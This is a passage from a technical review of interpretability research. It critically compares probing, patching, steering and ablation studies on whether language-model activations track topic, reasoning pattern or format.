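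Small test sets create another problem, because even a random direction can separate two groups well. Yen asked a model to split biographies, each with one altered year, into separate claims, then compared claims that restored the true year with claims that copied the altered one. A probe trained on a different dataset of contradictions had an AUC of 0.98 at the last layer, where 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and it no longer did so there when Yen drew the directions to match the way the claims' activations vary. Researchers therefore need to compare a transfer score with the scores of many random directions as well as with 0.5.

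### Patching, steering and ablation

A probe that transfers perfectly across formats shows that the activations contain information about topic in a consistent form, but the model may not use that information. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and observing the output.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a letter about cooking and a letter about tax both end with "start with the". The researcher runs the model on the cooking letter and saves the layer 15 activation at the final "the". The researcher then runs the model on the tax letter, replaces the activation at the same place with the saved one, and lets the later layers continue. If "butter" becomes much more likely as the next word, the copied activation contains information about cooking that the later layers use.

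A crossed set is well suited to patching because it provides pairs of texts that differ in only one factor. Copying between two letters changes the topic, while copying from a cooking letter to cooking steps changes the format. The researcher can also copy only part of an activation:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{tax}} + P\,(h_{\text{cooking}} - h_{\text{tax}})$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along chosen directions, such as those that separate the topics.

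Steering adds a vector to the activation instead of replacing it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + a\,v$$

The vector $v$ could be the average cooking activation minus the average tax activation, and $a$ sets the steering strength. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction, especially if $a$ is so large that no ordinary text would produce the resulting activation.

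Ablation removes information, either by setting some units to zero or by deleting the part of each activation that lies along certain directions. If the model can no longer name the topic, it probably needed what was removed. But the removed part may have carried other information too, or removing it may have disrupted the model generally.

Each method needs a comparison with random changes of similar size. In Yuan and Su's patching experiments, replacing ten random directions left the most likely next token unchanged about 99% of the time, so a high percentage of unchanged tokens doesn't by itself show that the replaced directions matter.

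Ablation can also remove less than it appears to. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, deleted directions associated with language from the activations of four models reading mathematics problems in eleven languages. In three of the models, a probe trained before the deletion then identified the language only 24% to 36% of the time. But a new probe trained on the edited activations was still more than 99.7% accurate. Deleting high-variance directions chosen without language labels also disrupted the old probe. The fair test of whether an edit has removed format is therefore to train a new probe afterwards.

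An edit may also change behaviour for an unexpected reason. One of these edits raised a model's accuracy on the problems from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Punglia and colleagues also raised accuracy without editing activations, by writing the prompt's worked examples in English or Chinese, so the edit may have worked by pushing the model towards languages it handles better. An edit intended to remove format could similarly improve answers by making the model write in a more familiar format.

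### Heads that drive the answer and heads that ignore the format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) provide the clearest comparison of causal and similarity methods on a crossed set in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They crossed seven relations with three formats. The relations were antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, present and past tense, and singular and plural. The formats were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination, 1,050 in total, and studied two Llama 3.1 models (8B and 70B) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7B and 72B).

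Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by a word for the model to complete. The researchers looked for the attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) that represent the relation.

They ranked the heads by two methods. For the causal ranking, they broke the relation in a prompt by replacing the first word of each example, giving pairs such as "house → cold" and "eagle → small". They then replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For the similarity ranking, they used RSA to score how well each head's outputs matched the prediction that prompts sharing a relation produce similar outputs, whatever their format.

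The two methods selected mostly different heads. The table shows how many heads ranked near the top in both, and the overlap expected if the rankings were unrelated, given the number of heads in each model.

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
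| **Qwen 2.5 72B** | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The most influential heads therefore differ from the most format-independent heads, but the two rankings are related. Their top 100 heads overlap about three to seven times as much as expected by chance.

The researchers summed the outputs of the top causal heads to get a "function vector" for each prompt, and summed the outputs of the top RSA heads to get a "concept vector". In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even when the relations differed. Concept vectors averaged 0.55, so format still affected them, but less. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt.

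Some of this contrast follows from the method, since RSA selected the concept heads because their outputs grouped by relation. Function vectors could also still carry information about the relation despite the figure of 0.90, since a large shared average raises cosine similarity. Within multiple-choice prompts alone, the causal heads that were important in every format did group the prompts by relation.

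Steering was a more independent test, with new prompts. Each prompt mixed examples of one relation with examples of English-to-French translation, and the model normally continued with a translation. The researchers added a vector for the non-translation relation and measured whether the answer fitting that relation became more likely. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2%. This table shows which token's probability rose the most, in percentage points, after they added an antonym vector.

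| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-ended English** | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| **Open-ended French** | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| **Multiple choice** | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French antonyms (such as "su", probably the start of "sucré"), and the one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the bracket that begins an answer such as "(d)". Concept vectors pushed it towards the English antonym every time.

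This example is probably favourable, because the researchers used antonyms to choose the number of heads and the steering strength. Across the other relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, but often lost it when the formats differed. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. They had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a relation already in the prompt rather than introduce one.

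The causal method might have favoured format-specific heads because it patched between prompts in the same format. The researchers therefore repeated it across formats in the 70B model, for all six combinations of source and target. In each combination, between one and four of the top five heads were among the original function heads, and none were among the concept heads. The two combinations with multiple choice as the target add little evidence, because the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.01 or 0.02. In the other four, the largest increase was between 0.12 and 0.41.

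The parts of a model that represent something the same way across formats can therefore differ from the parts that drive its output. The heads that RSA identifies as representing topic independently of format may have little effect on what the model writes. Patching may find heads whose outputs depend heavily on format. This is a stronger warning than the finding that variance doesn't measure use, because here the researchers selected directly for format-independence and still missed the most influential heads.

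The experiment doesn't establish what the concept heads do. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads might detect a relation that the function heads then carry out, or might be a backup. Patching one head at a time can't rule out a larger role. If ten heads carry the same information, restoring one may hardly change the answer even though restoring all ten could change it a lot. Patching the concept heads as a group would test whether they have a larger combined effect.

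Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found much better transfer with another kind of function vector. The study tested six models on 12 tasks, with eight templates per task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, vectors for antonyms produced the right answer 74% of the time, both on the template they came from and on other templates. The largest drop in that model was for translation into Spanish, from 83% on the original template to 66% on others.

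The two studies may well be compatible. Nadaf's templates were all short English prompts, which differ less from one another than an open-ended question does from a multiple-choice one. Nadaf also calculated each vector as the average activation with examples minus the average without them. If both averages come from the same template, this subtraction removes much of the template's effect. Opiełka and colleagues added up the heads' outputs without such a subtraction. Subtracting each format's average from the function vectors before steering would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference in method.

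Nadaf's results are also evidence against using similarity to predict transfer. Once the task was known, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1% more of the variation in how well they transferred. Failure to decode an answer also did not predict failure to steer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the model's output layer could not decode the right answer from the unsteered activations at any layer. A more flexible probe could decode it in five of those cases.

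### Silencing a relational pattern or a topic

Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, used ablation to separate a text's topic from a pattern of relationships that can occur in many topics. One such pattern is the tipping point, in which a system changes suddenly after crossing a threshold, whether the text is about ecosystems, cells or politics. Such a pattern is closer to the order of inference in a proof than to layout or register, so the study concerns something a model might separate from topic, but not format in the usual sense.

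The experiment used Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 1.1 million neurons in its multilayer perceptrons. For each pattern and topic, Nordfors selected the neurons that contributed most in each layer. Each set contained between 40,000 and 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the total, and accounted for about half of the total weight assigned to that pattern or topic. Nordfors silenced a set by zeroing its neurons at every token, then asked the model to name the text's pattern and subject.

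For a text about ecosystem collapse, the unedited model named the pattern "critical transition" and the subject "ecosystem resilience". With the tipping-point neurons silenced, it named the pattern as the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people overestimate their own ability, but still connected the text with ecology. With the ecology neurons silenced, it named the pattern "critical phenomenon" and the subject "biophysics". Silencing either the pattern neurons or the subject neurons gave similar results for a text about political gridlock.

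Psychologists call this a double dissociation. Without the reverse test, the loss of the pattern could mean that patterns are harder to name and any damage affects them first. The reverse test makes that explanation less likely, because the model lost the topic but kept the pattern. Nordfors shows the reverse test for only these two texts, but shows the loss of the pattern for 14 texts covering four patterns, including one text in Chinese and one in Japanese.

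As a control, Nordfors silenced random sets of at least as many neurons in every layer, and the model still named both the pattern and the topic. The number of silenced neurons therefore can't explain the result, but the selected neurons may be unusually active or important in general. Silencing another pattern's neurons is a better control. Nordfors reports this in the appendix for ten English texts, and the model still named the original pattern.

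The study doesn't show how often the separation works. Nordfors ran the test on all the texts and then chose which cases to present. On most of the texts, silencing the pattern's neurons removed the pattern from the answer. Cases where the topic also survived were less common, but the paper gives no rates for either outcome. It also doesn't describe how Nordfors built the neuron maps that assign weights to patterns and topics. Other researchers can therefore rerun the test with the published sets, but they can't check how the sets were made or make new ones the same way.

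Some of the successful cases are also debatable. After Nordfors silenced the tipping-point neurons, the model labeled the subject of the ecosystem text "Ecological Nonsense" and described its terminology as invented. The scoring counted this as keeping the topic, but the answer suggests that the edit damaged the model's understanding of the whole text. For a text about websites for sharing research papers, the answer changed from "network effects" to "self-feeding loop". The scoring counted the pattern as lost, though the new answer describes much the same process. Human raters who don't know which neurons Nordfors silenced could judge such answers more reliably, especially if they saw the answers for every text.

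## What crossed experiments have found in language models

Published results seem to conflict on whether activations follow content or format. Yuan and Su found that activations mostly followed format, while a study of matched texts found that they mostly followed topic. In a study of logical arguments, they followed either language or logic, depending on the measure. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the researchers built their texts and which part of the activations they measured.

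### Eighteen reasoning patterns in six forms

Yuan and Su built a benchmark called TriForm that fully crosses 18 reasoning concepts with six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation, and a list of labelled steps. Each concept has three instances with different numbers or names, so there are 18 × 6 × 3 = 324 texts.

A "concept" here is a pattern of reasoning, such as modular arithmetic, transitive ordering or a chain of causes, not a subject like cooking or tax. But a problem about directions needs words such as "north", and one about arithmetic needs numbers, so shared vocabulary may partly explain any similarity in activations between texts on the same concept.

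Yuan and Su recorded the last token's activation at every layer of five models, none of them instruction-tuned. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test two predictions, that texts sharing a concept have similar activations and that texts sharing a form have similar activations. The table gives the highest score at any layer and that score as a percentage of the maximum possible.

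| Model | Concept score | Form score | Concept, % of ceiling | Form, % of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL** | 0.100 | 0.430 | 26% | 67% |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 0.126 | 0.501 | 33% | 78% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 0.150 | 0.485 | 39% | 76% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 0.200 | 0.529 | 52% | 82% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.165 | 0.525 | 43% | 82% |

The two texts in a pair share a concept 5.3% of the time and a form 16.4% of the time. The highest possible score is √(3p(1−p)), where p is the share of pairs that match, so the ceiling is about 0.39 for concept and 0.64 for form. The raw form scores are 2.6 to 4.3 times the concept scores, but only 1.6 to 2.6 times after each score is divided by its ceiling.

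Even this comparison understates the effect of concept, because the concept and form scores can't both reach their maximums. If every pair in the same form were closer than every pair in different forms, the concept score could be at most 0.27. Mistral's concept score of 0.20 is therefore a fairly strong effect in a space where form dominates.

Some details of the texts probably favored either concept or form. Of the 2,754 pairs that share a concept, 810 are the same instance in two forms, so they may share numbers or names as well as reasoning. Using the last token may have favored form, since the English and French examples of modus ponens end with a full stop and the mathematical one ends with the letter Q.

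The forms also differ in content. The English example concludes that the ground is wet, but the Python example defines a function without mentioning rain or drawing a conclusion. The function is named "modus_ponens", so a model could identify the concept without following any of the reasoning.

An earlier experiment in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) controlled vocabulary more tightly. It compared activations for sentences with activations for formal descriptions of their meaning. In 2,233 cases, it swapped two names in the description, which kept the words the same but made the meaning wrong. The sentences' activations were still closer to those for the correct descriptions than to those for the swapped ones. This is good evidence that some meaning survives a change of notation, but the experiment does not measure how large the effect of meaning is compared with that of notation.

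### Ten directions shared across forms

To isolate what the forms have in common, Yuan and Su averaged the activations of each concept's 18 texts, which cancels the main effect of form. They then found the ten directions along which the 18 averages differ most. When they measured only along these directions, the concept score rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, while the form score fell to 0.12 in GPT-2 XL and to 0.06 or less in the other models.

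The rise is partly built in, because the researchers chose the directions to separate these concepts in these texts. The fall is more informative, because averaging over forms keeps the main effect of form from influencing the choice of directions but doesn't force texts in different forms to lie close together along them.

Yuan and Su also left out 3, 6 or 9 concepts, found the directions from the rest, and scored the omitted concepts. In the three models they list, the scores were 0.39 to 0.42 with three concepts omitted and 0.28 to 0.33 with nine. Comparing fewer concepts raises the ceiling, to 0.81 for three and 0.53 for nine, so these results are weaker than the original ones even though the raw scores are similar. The omitted concepts reached 48% to 62% of the ceiling, compared with 82% to 95% for the concepts used to find the directions. The full activations reached 26% in GPT-2 XL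 and 52% in Mistral, so the result for omitted concepts is about twice as high in GPT-2 XL but little or no improvement in Mistral.

The directions agreed well between models, with average canonical correlations (correlations between the best-matching directions) of 0.79 to 0.92. Some agreement is automatic, because eighteen averages span at most 17 dimensions. For the averages themselves, any two sets of ten dimensions must therefore share at least three.

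The patching results are the hardest to interpret. Yuan and Su replaced the last-token activation of a text in one form with that of the same concept in another form, then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Replacing the whole activation preserved 44% to 56% of them. Replacing only the ten directions with the most variance preserved 60% to 74%, and replacing only the ten concept directions preserved 90% to 96%. Yuan and Su conclude that the concept directions are sufficient for reasoning across forms.

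However, random directions scored even higher, so a high score means only that the replacement did little harm. That could be because the two forms represent the concept in the same way or because these directions hardly affect the next token. Patching in a *different* concept would separate the two explanations, because the output should change more if the model uses these directions to represent the concept. All five estimates also lie above their own 95% confidence intervals, an unexplained inconsistency. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the estimate is 0.943 and the interval runs from 0.87 to 0.90.

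Deleting directions gave a clearer result. Yuan and Su measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. Deleting the ten concept directions gave a divergence of 0.05 to 0.43, and deleting five form directions gave 0.70 to 2.02. In the four newer models, the effect of form was 14 to 21 times that of concept. Form therefore matters more than concept to both the distances and the next token, though the form directions also hold more variance, so deleting them alters the activation more.

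That is to be expected for these texts, since most of them have already reached their conclusion and the next token depends mainly on whether the document is in Python or French. If the texts stopped just before the conclusion, the next token would depend on the inference, and the concept directions might matter much more.

### The gap between prose and code

When Yuan and Su replaced whole activations, the result depended heavily on the two forms. These are the shares of likely next tokens that stayed the same, averaged over layers, across the five models:

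| Source and target | Tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| **English into mathematics** | 65–73% |
| **English into Chinese** | 27–50% |
| **English into Python** | 16–22% |
| **Python into mathematics** | 14–35% |

They interpret this as a division between declarative forms, which state what is true, and procedural forms, which give steps to carry out. The Chinese result does not fit this interpretation well, because Chinese prose is as declarative as English prose, yet patching between them preserved much less than patching from English into mathematics.

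A simpler explanation is that the score depends on what normally follows each kind of text. After a patch in a late layer, the model tends to predict whatever would have followed the source text. Newlines and common English words could follow both an English argument and a line of notation, while Chinese prose and Python continue differently. Comparing the most likely next tokens of the two *unpatched* texts would give the missing baseline. A researcher could test the declarative explanation directly by crossing the two properties, writing procedures in English and declarative statements in a logic programming language.

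Yuan and Su also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which shows little sign of the gap. CKA compares how the same items are arranged in two forms, with 1 meaning an identical arrangement. Its peak values were 0.75 to 0.87 between languages and 0.76 to 0.83 among prose, code and mathematics. CKA subtracts each form's average first, so a uniform shift between prose and code wouldn't lower it, whereas patching transfers the shift along with everything else. The CKA values are also hard to interpret without a baseline from shuffled items, because with 54 texts per form and thousands of dimensions, even unrelated activations can score high.

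### Logic crossed with topic and language

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, treated topic as a separate factor. They had GPT-5 write 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps and rewrite each for 20 topics, such as weather and sports, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, for a total of 2,430 texts.

For each step, they averaged the final layer's activations over the step's tokens. They compared texts by the positions of these averages, the change from one step to the next, and how sharply the path through the averages bends at each step. These results are for Qwen3 0.6B; the other five models gave similar patterns.

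| Average similarity | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position** | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| **Change between steps** | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| **Bending of the path** | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the positions as dominated by topic and language, but topic has only a tiny lead over logic in the table. The 0.30 for topic probably overstates its effect, because about 24% of the pairs that share a topic also share a language. If the averages include those pairs, they alone would contribute about 0.2. The same is true of logic. Measuring either effect requires the average for pairs that share nothing, which the comparison does not include.

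Logic becomes the strongest factor once the researchers subtract each step's activation from the next, but part of this result follows from the subtraction itself. If an activation is the sum of contributions from the topic, the language and the current step, subtraction cancels the first two because they are the same in both steps. The remaining difference must come from the steps, and could reflect either their logic or wording that goes with a kind of step, such as "suppose" or "therefore".

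As a control, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentences. The similarity of the changes fell to between 0.02 and 0.04, while the similarity of the positions hardly moved. This shows that order matters, but shuffling would also misalign the wording of corresponding steps. A word-count baseline for the same texts would be a better test of whether the model represents the logic. The results are still useful for separating topic from language, because each topic appears in every language.

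### Matched texts in GPT-2 and Gemma

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a conclusion that seems opposite to Yuan and Su's. It compares 688 short texts in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. The texts fall into seven categories and form 241 matched sets, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight".

The study used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of many possible features, only some of which are active for any one text. For each category and form, the author picked out five "specialist" features, which respond strongly to those texts but rarely to texts in other categories. Different forms of the same content mostly had different specialists. The average overlap between sets was 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma, where 1 means identical sets. Both values correspond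 to between one and two shared features.

The complete lists of feature values for texts in the same category but different forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 in GPT-2, compared with 0.14 for texts in different categories. In Gemma, the figures were 0.83 and 0.70. The author concludes that specialist features detect form, while the representation as a whole follows topic.

The design can't support that conclusion, because most forms occur in only one category. Code and pseudocode occur only in the Python category, and first and third person only in the conversational one. Only the two sets of mathematics texts share their forms. The experiment therefore shows that changing a text's form changes which specialist features respond. To show that a feature detects the form itself, the author would need to find it responding to the same form in another category. This is possible with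 the two mathematics sets, which make a small crossed table.

The overlap of 0.15 is also weaker evidence against topic representation than it sounds. In GPT-2, 13 of the 19 pairs of forms shared at least one specialist, whereas two random sets of five features out of 24,576 would almost never overlap.

Some of the categories are also not topics. One consists of phrases in Spanish, French and German, and three others are registers (social media posts, formal writing and conversation). The formal category includes both laboratory observations and statutes. So whole activation patterns that "follow topic" here may well be following language or register, which Yuan and Su would count as form.

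Nesting also favours the categories in one of the post's main comparisons, the silhouette score, which measures whether a text is closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. When the groups are forms, the nearest other group will often have the same content in another form, which lowers the form score. The category scores were higher than the form scores by 0.04 in GPT-2 and 0.08 in Gemma, and nesting could easily produce differences this small.

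The author also deleted specialist features to see whether the model's most likely next token changed. Deleting the Spanish feature at one layer of Gemma changed that token for about 91% of prompts, while deleting features for formal English changed it for almost none. Some of these features clearly affect the output, but the clearest example is a language feature.

### Studies that don't cross the two

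A study that keeps the format fixed can show that activations reflect topic rather than differences in layout. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues used 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, all with options labelled A to D. They clustered the last token's activations and scored how well the clusters matched the subjects, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

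In Llama 3 8B, the match between activation clusters and subjects was at most 0.27 when the prompt contained only the question, and reached 0.82 when five example questions came first. Doimo and colleagues conclude that examples help the model to organise questions by subject. But they drew the examples from a set with only five per subject, so all the five-example prompts on a subject seem to have contained the same five questions, in varying order. Several hundred shared words could produce tight clusters in early layers, where the match was highest. Using examples from another subject would show how much of the 0.82 comes from repeated text. The 0.27 doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence about the questions themselves. Because format never varied, these results can't be used to compare the effects of subject and format.

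Task can also be mistaken for topic. In *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, Wu and Varshney (2025) trained a small model on 50 artificial tasks, each with many differently worded instructions. The model's activations came to cluster by task. They separated even instructions that differed in a single word but called for different tasks, so similar wording can't explain all of the clustering.

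The evidence from existing language models is weaker. Wu and Varshney took 16 tasks and had ChatGPT reword each instruction 50 times. In the best layer of each of five models, clusters matched three broad categories (knowledge, linguistic and translation tasks) with F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.96. The scores fell to 0.47 to 0.65 when the labels were the 16 sets of instructions. Each wording belongs to only one task, and instructions to translate presumably share words that the others lack. A full crossing is impossible because the instruction defines the task, but a researcher could put every instruction in the same set of frames, such as a polite letter or a terse command.

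In *From Topic to Transition Structure*, Dury (2026) grouped passages by their role in a story. He started with embeddings of 25 million passages from 9,766 books and trained a small network to bring together passages that occur near each other in the same book. The original embeddings clustered by subject, such as money or fear. The new network's clusters included "direct confrontation and negotiation", with passages from more than 5,000 books.

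This shows that researchers can group the same passages in different ways by training on a different signal. The narrative clusters come from the added network, so they aren't evidence about how a language model groups the passages. The contrast with topic also rests mainly on reading and naming the clusters, and some of the finer ones, such as a cluster about cats, are plainly topics. Researchers could measure the contrast directly by writing the same confrontation in several settings, and several kinds of scene in each setting.

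*Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content* describes a small experiment on Llama 3.2 3B that crossed topic with style of reasoning rather than format. The model wrote about each topic in five styles, including analogy, contrast and Socratic questioning, always in ordinary paragraphs. A classifier using attention patterns and other internal measurements identified the style with about 70% accuracy on topics absent from its training, compared with 20% for guessing.

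A classifier that used only word counts scored within two percentage points of that. The post bases its stronger claim on a later comparison, in which a neural network trained on internal features scored 78% and one trained on word counts scored 14%. The word-count network probably overfitted, since it scored below chance and the simpler classifier had done far better with word counts. The most promising result is for Socratic texts alone, which were identified 65% of the time from internal features and 45% from word counts, but there were only 18 such texts. According to a footnote, topic explained more of the variation in the raw measurements than reasoning style did.

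### Why the results seem to disagree

These studies measured different things at different depths.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Layers | What it followed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yuan and Su** | Last-token activations | All | Form |
| **Zhou and colleagues** | Averages over each reasoning step | Final | Language |
| **Zhou and colleagues** | Changes between steps | Final | Logic |
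| ***An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*** | All sparse features | Four, from the middle onwards | Category, often a register |
| **Doimo and colleagues** | Last-token activations | Early | Subject |
| **Doimo and colleagues** | Last-token activations | Late | Answer letter, in some models |

Layer depth explains part of the disagreement. In Llama 3 8B, Doimo and colleagues found the best match with subject around layers 3 and 4 of 32, and in the similar Llama 3.1 8B, Yuan and Su found the highest concept score at layer 9. Activations in late layers depend more on what the model is about to write. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 70B grouped its late activations by answer letter, with a match of about 0.45. In Gemma, the matched-text study found clustering by category only in the final layer, but it included no layers before layer 23 of 42,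 so it would have missed an early peak.

The question in the prompt also affects which property dominates. Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave Llama 3 8B a set of 1,920 short stories that varied in both topic and emotion, and asked either what the text was about or what emotion it expressed. Across their models and datasets, activations at the end of the prompt moved towards the property in the question, and the effect grew with depth. Two researchers using the same crossed texts and model could therefore disagree about which property dominates because their prompts differed. Yuan and Su's texts included no separate question about the reasoning, so at the last token the model mainly had to predict how such a document continues, which favours form.

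Researchers can get opposite results from the same text depending on which part of the model's activations they compare. Suppose two versions of a sum each activate 100 features equally strongly and share 50 of them. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, which is high if unrelated texts score 0.14. But if a researcher compares only the five most selective features of each version, and these all come from the unshared half, the overlap is zero, and both results are correct. The attention heads that Opiełka and colleagues studied also differ, with some much more independent of format than others, and Nordfors could suppress a text's pattern while leaving its topic largely intact. Researchers who claim that a model represents topic or format should therefore specify which part of the model they mean.

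Measures differ in how much weight they give to large effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yuan and Su's concept score was only 0.165, yet a probe trained on one form identified the concept in another form 54% of the time, far above chance. The distances used for the score mostly reflect the large differences between forms, but a probe can rely on a few dimensions in which the concepts differ.

By contrast, when Wettig and colleagues clustered web pages, the clusters followed topic far more than format. They used an embedding model, and their formats were mostly kinds of ordinary web writing, which differed from each other far less than Yuan and Su's forms did. Neither result is enough to predict how a language model would arrange letters and FAQs about cooking and tax.
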